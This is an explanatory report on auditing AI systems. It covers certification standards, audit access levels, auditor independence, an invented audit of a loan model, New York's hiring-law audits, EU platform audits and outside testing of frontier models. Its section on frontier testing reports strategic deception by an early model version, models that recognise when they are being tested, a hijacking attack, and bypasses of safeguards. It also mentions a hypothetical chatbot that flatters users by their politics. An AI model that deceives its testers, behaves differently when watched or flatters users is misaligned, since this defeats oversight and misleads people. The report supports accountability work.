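A vendor may offer the bank an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in place of an audit of the model. This 2023 standard covers AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates, including the competence of their auditors. This makes a certificate more credible, but it still covers the management system rather than the model.

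Buscemi and colleagues point out that ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for processes and contains no procedures for verifying the AI Act's requirements. A certification auditor can confirm that the vendor has a procedure for setting error limits, and that someone followed it and signed the results. A vendor that allowed its model to miss 60% of defaulters could pass if it had assessed and accepted the risk as prescribed. The auditor also works from samples and may never open the file on the loan model. Certificates usually last three years, with yearly checks, and a vendor that retrains its model every quarter would release 12 versions in that time.

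The certificate is still useful because a vendor with working procedures is more likely to notice drift and to have kept the records that a technical auditor needs. The bank should check which products and offices the certificate covers, then ask for the test report on the version it is buying.

### From internal audits to outside ones

An early template for auditing AI systems came from a team based mostly at Google. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, proposed an internal audit with five stages, each of which leaves documents behind:

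1. Scoping: the auditors establish what the product is for, whom it could harm and which of the company's principles apply.
2. Mapping: they find out who built which part, interview those people and begin a list of possible failures.
3. Artifact collection: they gather the documentation, such as datasheets and model cards, and note what is missing.
4. Testing: they test the system, giving priority to the risks they have found.
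5. Reflection: they consider the results and what the company should do about them.

The team borrowed tools from older industries. In failure modes and effects analysis, which comes from aerospace, engineers list how each part could fail and what would happen as a result. The design history file, which comes from medical device makers, is a record of every stage of development.

Raji and colleagues illustrated the method with two invented products. One was a tool that screens families for child abuse, where a false alarm could separate a family and a missed case could lead to a child's death. The other was a photo booth that takes a picture when someone smiles. They used the mapping stage to show that this seemingly harmless product could exclude autistic people and people from cultures where people are expected not to smile in formal photographs.

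The audit was internal because outsiders could usually only query a finished product, often after it had done harm. Raji and colleagues saw internal audits as a complement to external ones and described the work as "boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

Later work kept much of this sequence. Raji and colleagues measured products against a company's own principles because there were no accepted standards, whereas an auditor can now use the AI Act and a written specification. Researchers have also argued for giving outsiders the access that only employees once had. Owotogbe and colleagues describe a 2023 framework for auditing language models, which covers the developer, the model and the applications built on it, and a 2024 framework that includes monitoring after the assessment.

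### Requirements for a robustness audit

Those frameworks do not specify what a robustness audit needs, so Owotogbe and colleagues compiled a list of requirements. They screened 2,890 records, reviewed the full text of 606 and derived 43 requirements from the 74 studies they kept. They then invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn to rate each requirement. The 128 people who gave usable answers agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of their 5,504 ratings. Two of them pointed out that the list omitted components supplied by other organisations, so the researchers added a 44th requirement to cover these.

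Several of the requirements make the auditor narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence.

| Requirement | What it means for the loan model |
|---|---|
| State the claim, the system's boundary, the conditions covered and the exclusions | "Robust to missing incomes" and not "robust" |
| State what the auditor could not inspect and how this limits the conclusion | No access to source code means no finding on hidden rules |
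| Disclose who chose and paid the auditor, and any earlier work on the system | A firm that helped to build the model has to disclose this |
| Test whether a remedy works and whether it makes something else worse | Holding incomplete applications may prevent errors but delay urgent loans |
| Identify outside components and how their failure would affect the system | The credit bureau's data may change without notice |
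| Limit the conclusion if time or money ran out | Tests on one age group support a claim about that group |
| Reassess after important changes | A new cut-off reopens the question |

Support was highest (88.3%) for making audit tools compatible with the system under review and lowest (71.9%) for deciding how closely to involve different groups according to their risk. Independent review received 75.8%, just above the study's 75% threshold for "strongly supported".

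The comments were often more informative than the ratings. The survey asked whether audits should apply measures that make a model more robust, and one respondent objected to "a conflation of auditing with engineering". In the final list, auditors instead assess whether such measures work. This correction is important because an auditor who repairs a model would be judging their own work at the next audit.

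The ratings are weak evidence that the list is right, partly because few people would disagree that auditors should document their evidence. About four in five respondents had between a few months and three years of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, and only a third had taken part in an audit or assessment of AI robustness. 57% were aged 18 to 24. The literature search required words such as "interview" or "survey", so it may have left out technical studies. Deloitte, which sells audits, helped to fund the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

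Nobody has yet tested the requirements in a real audit, so it is unknown whether they improve audits, or whether two auditors who followed them would reach the same conclusion about the same system. For now, the list is best used to find gaps in an audit plan.

### What the auditor can examine

An auditor's access to a system determines which conclusions they can support. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes three main kinds of access, with "grey-box" access to some of a model's internals as an intermediate form.

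| Access | What the auditor examines | What it can reveal | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for inputs of the auditor's choice | Error rates, unstable decisions, different treatment of matched applicants | Causes, and failures that nobody thought to look for |
| White-box | The model's parameters and internal calculations | Weak points that software can calculate, rules the model has learned, abilities that return after retraining | Where the data came from and how staff use the output |
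| Outside-the-box | Data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Unrepresentative data, shortcuts in development, known problems | Whether the released model behaves as described |

An auditor with black-box access, who sees only a model's outputs, can find failures but can rarely rule them out, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box auditor can collect examples in which the chatbot does not do this. Showing that the model's internal calculations contain no trace of whether a user is liberal or conservative would be much stronger evidence, though they caution that the tools for reading those calculations are still imperfect.

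White-box access to the loan model is easier to use if the model is a small decision tree, because an auditor can then read every split and see whether age affects the result.

Some companies have argued that outputs are enough for an audit. In 2021, Google told EU legislators that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

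*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least black-box access. Outputs are concrete evidence about the system being audited, and the method works for any type of model. Documents don't provide this direct evidence. For example, the auditor discovered the wrong cut-off in the loan vendor's test report only by running the released model. The two positions are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The auditor should not accept the vendor's documents as a substitute for running the model.

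Wider access also increases the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that never releases the parameters, or having them work in a secure room at the company, under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. On-site work has precedents, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities. Brundage and colleagues add that the company should not be able to watch the tests, because it could later tune its models to pass them. When they wrote in January 2026, outside evaluators of the most capable models rarely, if ever, received training data or access to model internals.

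### How much confidence an audit supports

Two auditors can both report finding no serious problem, even if one sent queries for three weeks and the other spent a year inside the company. Brundage, of the audit research institute AVERI, and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to make this difference visible. The levels apply to developers of frontier AI, and the costs given for them are loose estimates.

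| Level | Time and cost | Access | Can detect | Cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Outputs of several versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Practice that differs from the documents; any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, logs, decision records, interviews | Careless work; favourable results picked from many | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
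| 3, high | Years; several million dollars a year | All models, processes and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

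Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Level 1 relies so heavily on the company's own statements that it would not count as an audit in some other fields. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible in January 2026, but Brundage and colleagues thought these levels might become feasible during 2027 if investment began soon.

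The level describes confidence in the conclusion, not the safety of the company, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. A single number can also hide uneven scrutiny, for example if auditors spent months on biological risks and a day on model theft. Many of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and would gain from a larger market for audits. Their argument may still be right, but outsiders should check the claim that companies need the more expensive levels.

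At these prices, few vendors of credit-scoring software could afford even a level 1 audit. Their customers can still ask which of the vendor's statements the auditor accepted without checking, the same question that the levels are based on.

Every audit conclusion also needs a rule for when it expires. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors list the conditions a conclusion depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and withdraw or downgrade the conclusion when one of them changes materially. Governance changes slowly, so reviewing it once or twice a year may be enough. A new release should trigger its own review, and software can monitor settings that change daily.

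### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee for the current audit does not depend on the result. Auditors of AI systems also depend on developers for access to models, and an auditor who embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next one.

The US tightened its rules on the independence of financial auditors after a major accounting fraud. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had audited the energy company Enron while also selling it consulting services, and failed to stop the fraud that led to Enron's collapse in 2001. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted such services and created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor, so executives no longer choose who checks their accounts,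 although the company still pays for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues want similar rules for AI, including an oversight body, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares in the company they audit. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, which has improved results in financial auditing. In other fields, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees is a common warning sign. Staying below that share would be hard in frontier AI, where there are few clients.

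Payment could instead come from insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator. Insurers look promising because they lose money if an auditor understates a risk. But there is little evidence on how well these arrangements work, and Brundage and colleagues do not recommend a particular one.

A loan vendor can adopt the cheaper safeguards now. Its board, rather than its head of development, should appoint the auditor for a fixed term. The contract should let the auditor tell customers if the vendor ends the audit early, because quietly dismissing an auditor before the report appears can be as useful to a company as choosing a lenient one.

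### The steps of an audit

The following short audit is invented, like the vendor and the bank. The bank's board commissions it.

1. Agree scope and criteria. The audit covers version 4.2 with a 20% cut-off, as the bank used it from January to March 2028. A missing income must change fewer than 1% of decisions, at least nine of ten loan officers must be able to explain a score, and fewer than 5% of rejections may lack a complete record. Recessions are out of scope because the vendor is repeating that test after the error in its report. The auditor writes down the methods and pass marks before seeing any results.
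2. Secure access. The auditor may run the released model on the vendor's servers and read the bank's logs, but may not see the source code. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the missing evidence against it, as financial auditors do.
3. Collect documents. These include the manual, the technical file, test reports and the contract between vendor and bank. The auditor checks that they all refer to the same version.
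4. Interview staff. The auditor speaks to developers and loan officers separately and asks about actual cases, such as the last time someone delayed a release. Raji and colleagues note that decisions which were each sensible in their own context can cause a failure in combination, and documents seldom show this.
5. Re-run the provider's tests, with the same records and settings, to see whether the reported results are genuine.
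6. Run new tests on cases that the provider left out or chose badly.
7. Weigh the evidence. A result measured on the released model counts for more than a signed summary, and a summary for more than an unsupported statement in an interview. The auditor also estimates how many people each problem affects.
8. Report. The vendor and the bank may correct factual errors in the draft, but the auditor decides on the conclusions and records any objections.
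9. Follow up. Each problem gets an owner, a deadline and a new test.

### Three findings on the loan model

The robustness finding came from the difference between steps 5 and 6. The vendor had deleted the income from 299 randomly chosen complete records, and no decisions changed. The auditor repeated the test and got the same result. But most of those records belonged to employees, while many people who leave out their income are self-employed.

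The auditor therefore took 299 applications that had actually arrived without an income and whose applicants had supplied it later, and scored each one with and without the income. The decision differed for 12 of them, or 4%. The 95% confidence interval is about 2% to 7%, which is entirely above the 1% limit. The bank receives 2,000 such applications a year, so it can expect about 80 changed decisions, whereas the vendor's result implied fewer than 20. The auditor recommends that the bank hold these applications until the income arrives.

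To test transparency, the auditor showed ten loan officers a score of 26% and asked what it meant. Three answered correctly that the model estimated a 26% risk of the applicant falling more than 90 days behind within a year. The other seven thought the applicant was among the riskiest 26% of applicants. The manual defines the score correctly, but only in an appendix. Ten officers are too few to estimate how common the mistake is across the bank, but three correct answers is clearly below the agreed minimum of nine. The auditor recommends showing the definition beside the score on the officers' screens.

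To check accountability, the auditor randomly selected 59 of the 1,700 rejection letters the bank sent in the quarter and looked for the matching log entries. Sampling from the log instead would have missed any decision the system never logged. All 59 letters had a matching entry, and each record was complete, including the name of the officer who confirmed the rejection. The recorded inputs reproduced the model's estimate each time.

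The formula for trials without a failure gives an exception rate below 5% at 95% confidence when 59 sampled records contain no exceptions, so up to 84 of the 1,700 records could still be defective. The sample also shows only that the bank recorded an officer's name, not that the officer had the power to overrule the model. The auditor would have to check that in interviews and in cases where an applicant complained.

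### Wording the conclusion

An auditor can undo careful work with one sentence that claims too much.

| Overstated | Supported by the evidence |
|---|---|
| The vendor's robustness tests are reliable. | We reproduced the vendor's test of missing incomes, but its records did not represent the applicants who leave out their income. |
| Loan officers do not understand the model. | Seven of the ten officers we asked misread the score. |
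| Every rejection is traceable. | We found no incomplete record in a random sample of 59 rejections, which supports an exception rate below 5% at 95% confidence. |
| The model complies with the AI Act. | We tested three criteria. The model and manual missed two, and we found no exceptions on the third. |

A reader who sees only the summary also needs to know the access, the exclusions, the auditor's interests and the expiry date. The full conclusion might read:

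"We examined version 4.2 with a 20% cut-off, as the bank used it from January to March 2028. Leaving out the income changed 12 of 299 decisions (4%), above the limit of 1%. Three of ten loan officers could explain a score, short of the target of nine. All 59 rejections that we drew at random from 1,700 had complete records, which supports an exception rate below 5% at 95% confidence. We ran the released model but did not see its source code or check the credit bureau's data. We did not examine recessions, deliberate attacks or discrimination. The bank's board chose and paid us. These conclusions lapse on 31 March 2029, or earlier if the model, the cut-off or a data source changes."

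Three months later the auditor returns. The bank now holds back applications that don't state an income, so the auditor checks that none of them received an automatic decision. The auditor also puts the question about the score to ten officers who did not take part the first time. If the vendor has retrained the model to handle missing incomes, the auditor repeats the test on 299 new applications, because the vendor has seen the old ones. The auditor must then also draw a new sample of rejections, because the conclusion about the logs applies only to the old version of the model.

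## What audits have achieved where they were required or tried

In the invented audit, the bank changed its process within three months of the report. Real audits have led to such changes less reliably. The fullest records come from a hiring law in New York City and from the EU's rules for large online platforms. Under both, the audited companies had considerable influence over what counted as compliance.

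### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 requires the auditor of a hiring tool to calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. If a tool passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but the law sets no minimum. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.7 can therefore comply by publishing it, though rejected applicants can then use the published ratio as evidence in a lawsuit.

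*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out past data, such as records from a particular period, if the choice is disclosed. The law's problems include data reliability and the narrow range of groups covered, according to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025).

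For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants.

Wright and colleagues found published audits for 18 of 391 employers but could not tell how many of the 391 were covered by New York City's AI hiring law. Compliance with the audit duty could have been anywhere from under 5%, if all were covered, to 100%, if only those 18 were, so they called the result "null compliance". The law covers only tools that replace or "substantially assist" a person's judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer that gives a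 score and an interview equal weight can therefore decide that it is exempt, and it doesn't have to tell anyone.

The same discretion makes the published audits weak evidence about hiring tools in general. Nearly all of them reported ratios above 0.8. This may be because the tools were fair, or because employers with worse results stopped using the tool or concluded that the law did not apply to them. An employer can commission an audit and read the result before deciding whether the law applies.

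The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the first two years of enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called the system "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department also relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's blog post, reports two complaints in those two years. The low number is not evidence that employers complied, because rejected applicants who never learn that an employer used a tool can't complain about it.

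The department accepted most of the recommendations and has since gained staff, money and a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now, although much of the department's recent activity concerns prices and subscriptions. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. More inspectors will help only partly while employers can exempt themselves without telling anyone. A duty to register exemptions, like the one in the EU's AI Act, would have let the students count the exempt employers.

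### Yearly audits of large platforms

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the auditor must also recommend measures for complying and a deadline.

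The first audit reports, on 19 services, appeared in late 2024. *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026) counts 19 services with a negative overall opinion in the second round, one with a positive opinion and one with a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram got no overall opinion.

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) breaks down the second round of audits by obligation. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in how people view the audit system.

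| Obligation | Positive | With comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep documents on risk assessments, Article 34(3) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Protect minors, Article 28(1) | 52% | 24% | 10% | 14% |
| Assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce those risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |
| Notify people of decisions on content they reported, Article 16(5) | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |

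Auditors were most willing to fail a platform on concrete duties that are easy to check, such as sending a notice that explains how to appeal. On the open-ended duty to reduce risks to society, they mostly made comments or reached no conclusion.

According to KPMG, negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% of all opinions between the two rounds, while positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. KPMG's categories add up to 100% without the obligations on which the auditor could not conclude, so the shares appear to exclude those. The mix of services also changed. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of any service, partly because its auditor gave one opinion per article of the law and KPMG counted it for every obligation in that article.

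### Why auditors did not conclude

Most of the gaps arose because auditors gave no conclusion on provisions that the European Commission was investigating. In the first round, the accounting firm EY did this for 14 provisions in its Facebook audit, because the Commission might hold evidence that EY had not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds nothing in Article 37 that permits this. A second opinion would also be most useful on the duties under investigation. The auditors understandably feared contradicting a later Commission decision, but they could have reported what they found and stated what they had not seen.

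FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave negative opinions on X's risk assessment even though the Commission was investigating it. FTI also noted that X had claimed to have a separate assessment of data-related risks but could not produce it. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), X declined to carry out the recommendations, citing the investigation, and hired another firm, BDO, for the next round. BDO gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation. By KPMG's count, BDO gave X no negative opinion on any single obligation in that round, but its overall opinion was negative because of the number of investigations.

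Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress had changed auditors. Changing auditors is legal, and other EU audit rules require it from time to time.

### How auditors handled undefined criteria

The DSA uses words such as "timely" and "frequently" without defining them. EY's contract with Meta, the owner of Facebook, stated that EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. EY therefore used the text of the law as its criterion, or Meta's definition where Meta had supplied one. Meta defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours. It defined "frequently" posting illegal content as at least seven violations in a year, which Holznagel considers surprisingly lenient. The reports at least made these definitions public, so regulators and researchers can dispute them.

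*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors tested the same duties in four first-round reports. One duty is not to show users ads based on profiling when the platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that they are minors.

- For Facebook and Instagram, "reasonable certainty" meant the age that users had stated themselves. Both platforms passed.
- YouTube's auditors wrote that it sorted minors from adults with "reasonable accuracy", but gave neither a figure nor a method. YouTube passed as well.

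TikTok's auditors gave a negative conclusion on another duty, to let users change how a platform recommends content, and admitted that they could not assess every change to the system over the year. Solarova and colleagues see a pattern in which auditors who admitted limits gave negative conclusions, while unsupported claims led to positive ones. Four reports, read only in their public versions, cannot establish this pattern, but an audit regime that worked this way would discourage auditors from admitting what they could not check.

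Auditors also avoided assessing the platforms' algorithms. EY stated that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte used similar wording for other platforms. This limits what can be concluded from one of the clearest improvements in the second round, the fall in negative opinions on recommender systems from between 13% and 25% to zero. The duties audited were to disclose the systems' main parameters and offer options, which a platform can do while its recommendations remain harmful.

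Solarova and colleagues propose that auditors test a platform's behaviour directly by creating simulated users, some posing as minors, giving them different interests and comparing the advertisements they receive. If the advertisements follow the interests of the supposed minors, the platform is probably profiling them, whatever it claims in its documents. The auditor would still need to decide how large a difference counts as profiling, because the law sets no threshold and researchers have not agreed on one.

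Clearer criteria seem to help. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that most companies measured themselves against those guidelines in the third round. The auditor FTI found Pornhub non-compliant with its duty to protect minors for the second year running. Pornhub again refused to check ages across its site, arguing that checks would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected that argument, but an auditor cannot force a platform to act.

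These problems will soon matter for AI products too. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), which brings it under the audit duty.

### Outside testing of frontier models

Outside tests of frontier models began as voluntary arrangements on terms the developers agreed to. The best-known government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Among independent evaluators, METR tests how well models work on their own, and Apollo Research tests them for deception. The examples below are from 2025 and come from the testers' and developers' own reports.

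| Tester and subject | Access | Finding | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, ChatGPT Agent | The product, with help from OpenAI's staff | Two new security flaws that, combined with a hijacking attack, worked about half the time | OpenAI fixed them within one business day |
| UK AISI, OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse | Unreleased safeguards, a model that does not refuse requests, the reasoning of internal monitors | More than a dozen reports of weaknesses | OpenAI changed its systems and retrained some filters |
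| Both institutes, Anthropic's safeguards | Early versions of the filters | Ways to get past them on many different questions | Anthropic redesigned part of the system |
| Apollo Research, Claude Opus 4 | An early version of the model | So much strategic deception that Apollo advised against releasing that version | Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version |
| METR, GPT-5 | Four weeks before release, with the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's answers to questions | No sign that the model could cause a catastrophe by acting on its own | OpenAI released the model |

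Developers acted on many of these findings, often quickly. But most of the findings were specific flaws in a safeguard, which a developer has good reason to fix and can fix without delaying a product for long. Apollo's advice was a harder test of whether a developer would act. Anthropic did not release the version Apollo had examined, but Anthropic itself judged whether the later version was good enough.

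The record is also selective, because developers and testers choose which findings to publish. Much of the evidence for the fixes comes from the developers. METR relied on OpenAI's answers about how it had trained GPT-5, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report. A tester in that position can find a dangerous ability, but any reassurance it gives is only as reliable as the information it received. Some models now recognise when they are being tested, which makes their behaviour in tests weaker evidence.

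### How audits go wrong

Each of these failures has a sign that a reader can look for in the report or in what follows it.

| Failure | Real case | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Local Law 144 audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability | The conclusion is about the whole product, while the tests cover one use or a few groups |
| Criteria chosen by the audited party | Meta's definition of "reasonable certainty" | The report repeats the words of the law or cites management's definition, with no reasons of the auditor's own |
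| A system tuned to the test | In April 2025 Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model tuned for conversation in a public ranking, and released a different one | Results fall on new questions, or the tested version is not the one on sale |
| Data prepared for the auditor | Employers may exclude past data from a Local Law 144 audit | The company picked the sample, and the auditor drew none of its own |
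| A report nobody acts on | X declined its auditor's recommendations | The same finding returns the next year, or a new auditor arrives after a bad report |

A company's description of its own system can mislead an auditor even when the company doesn't intend to deceive. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts, none of which had ever commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that an explanation appeared would have passed the system.

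Public bodies can also be slow to act on reports. In 2023 the New York State Comptroller criticised city agencies' "ad hoc" approach to governing their own use of AI. City & State (2026) reported that the city had made progress but still lacked a complete inventory of its AI tools, which it would need to identify those that have never been audited.

### Whether audits only lend legitimacy

Critics argue that audits mostly help companies look responsible, a practice they call "audit washing". A standard example is HireVue, which sells hiring software. In 2021 it announced that an outside audit had found its assessments fair, but the audit had examined only one use of them. Auditors also have a commercial incentive to reach mild conclusions. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes the DSA's audit duty as a foundation for a new auditing industry, whose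 customers are the companies under audit.

The DSA results do not fully fit this argument, because auditors paid by the platforms still gave 19 of 23 services a negative overall opinion, although a few failed obligations can be enough for one. The follow-up was weaker. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, but Albert notes that such decisions rest on the Commission's own findings, and it is unclear how much the audits contributed.

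The best evidence that an audit changed products comes from two studies. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from three companies that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and found that the software made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on those three companies and added two others.

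| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | In 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies named in the first audit later released better versions of their products. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, could have read the same study and tested their own products, but their error rates in 2018 were close to the other three companies' original rates. This suggests that being named publicly prompted the three companies to improve.

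The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and the three companies might have improved anyway. Those three also knew about the first test before they took the second, so part of their gain could come from tuning to similar photographs. Better accuracy also did not settle whether anyone should use such software, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its gender-guessing feature.

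So the claim that audits only lend legitimacy is too strong, though it describes some audits well. *Gender Shades* differed from most Local Law 144 audits in ways that plausibly explain its effect. The researchers chose the criteria, the companies did not pay them, and they published a specific failure that others could reproduce. CAISI's findings on ChatGPT Agent were just as specific, although OpenAI cooperated with the test. Independence probably matters most when the audited company does not want to fix the problem.

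### What compliance costs

The most cited cost estimates for the AI Act date from 2021, when the Act was still a proposal. Their main source is a study for the Commission by Andrea Renda and colleagues at the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The study assumes a high-risk system that costs €170,000 to develop.

| Estimate | Amount | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| CEPS study, all requirements for one system | €29,277, of which €10,733 is for robustness and accuracy | The provider did none of this before |
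| Commission's impact assessment, one system | €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification | Companies would do much of the work anyway |
| CEPS study, quality management system | €193,000 to €330,000 to set up, then €71,400 a year | The company has no such system yet |
| Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal | Up to €400,000 for a company with €10 million in turnover | The company needs a new quality management system |

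The estimates differ mainly in what they assume a company already does. Renda and colleagues objected that the €400,000 figure treated a worst case as typical, since many companies already have a quality management system and most AI systems are not high-risk.

The fixed cost of that system burdens small vendors most. By the CEPS figures, a vendor that starts from nothing and sells one high-risk system would pay about €222,000 to €359,000 before yearly upkeep. If it sold ten systems, it would pay about €49,000 to €62,000 per system. The loan vendor might spend far more than €10,733 on robustness if it runs all the tests for recessions, missing data and dishonest brokers.
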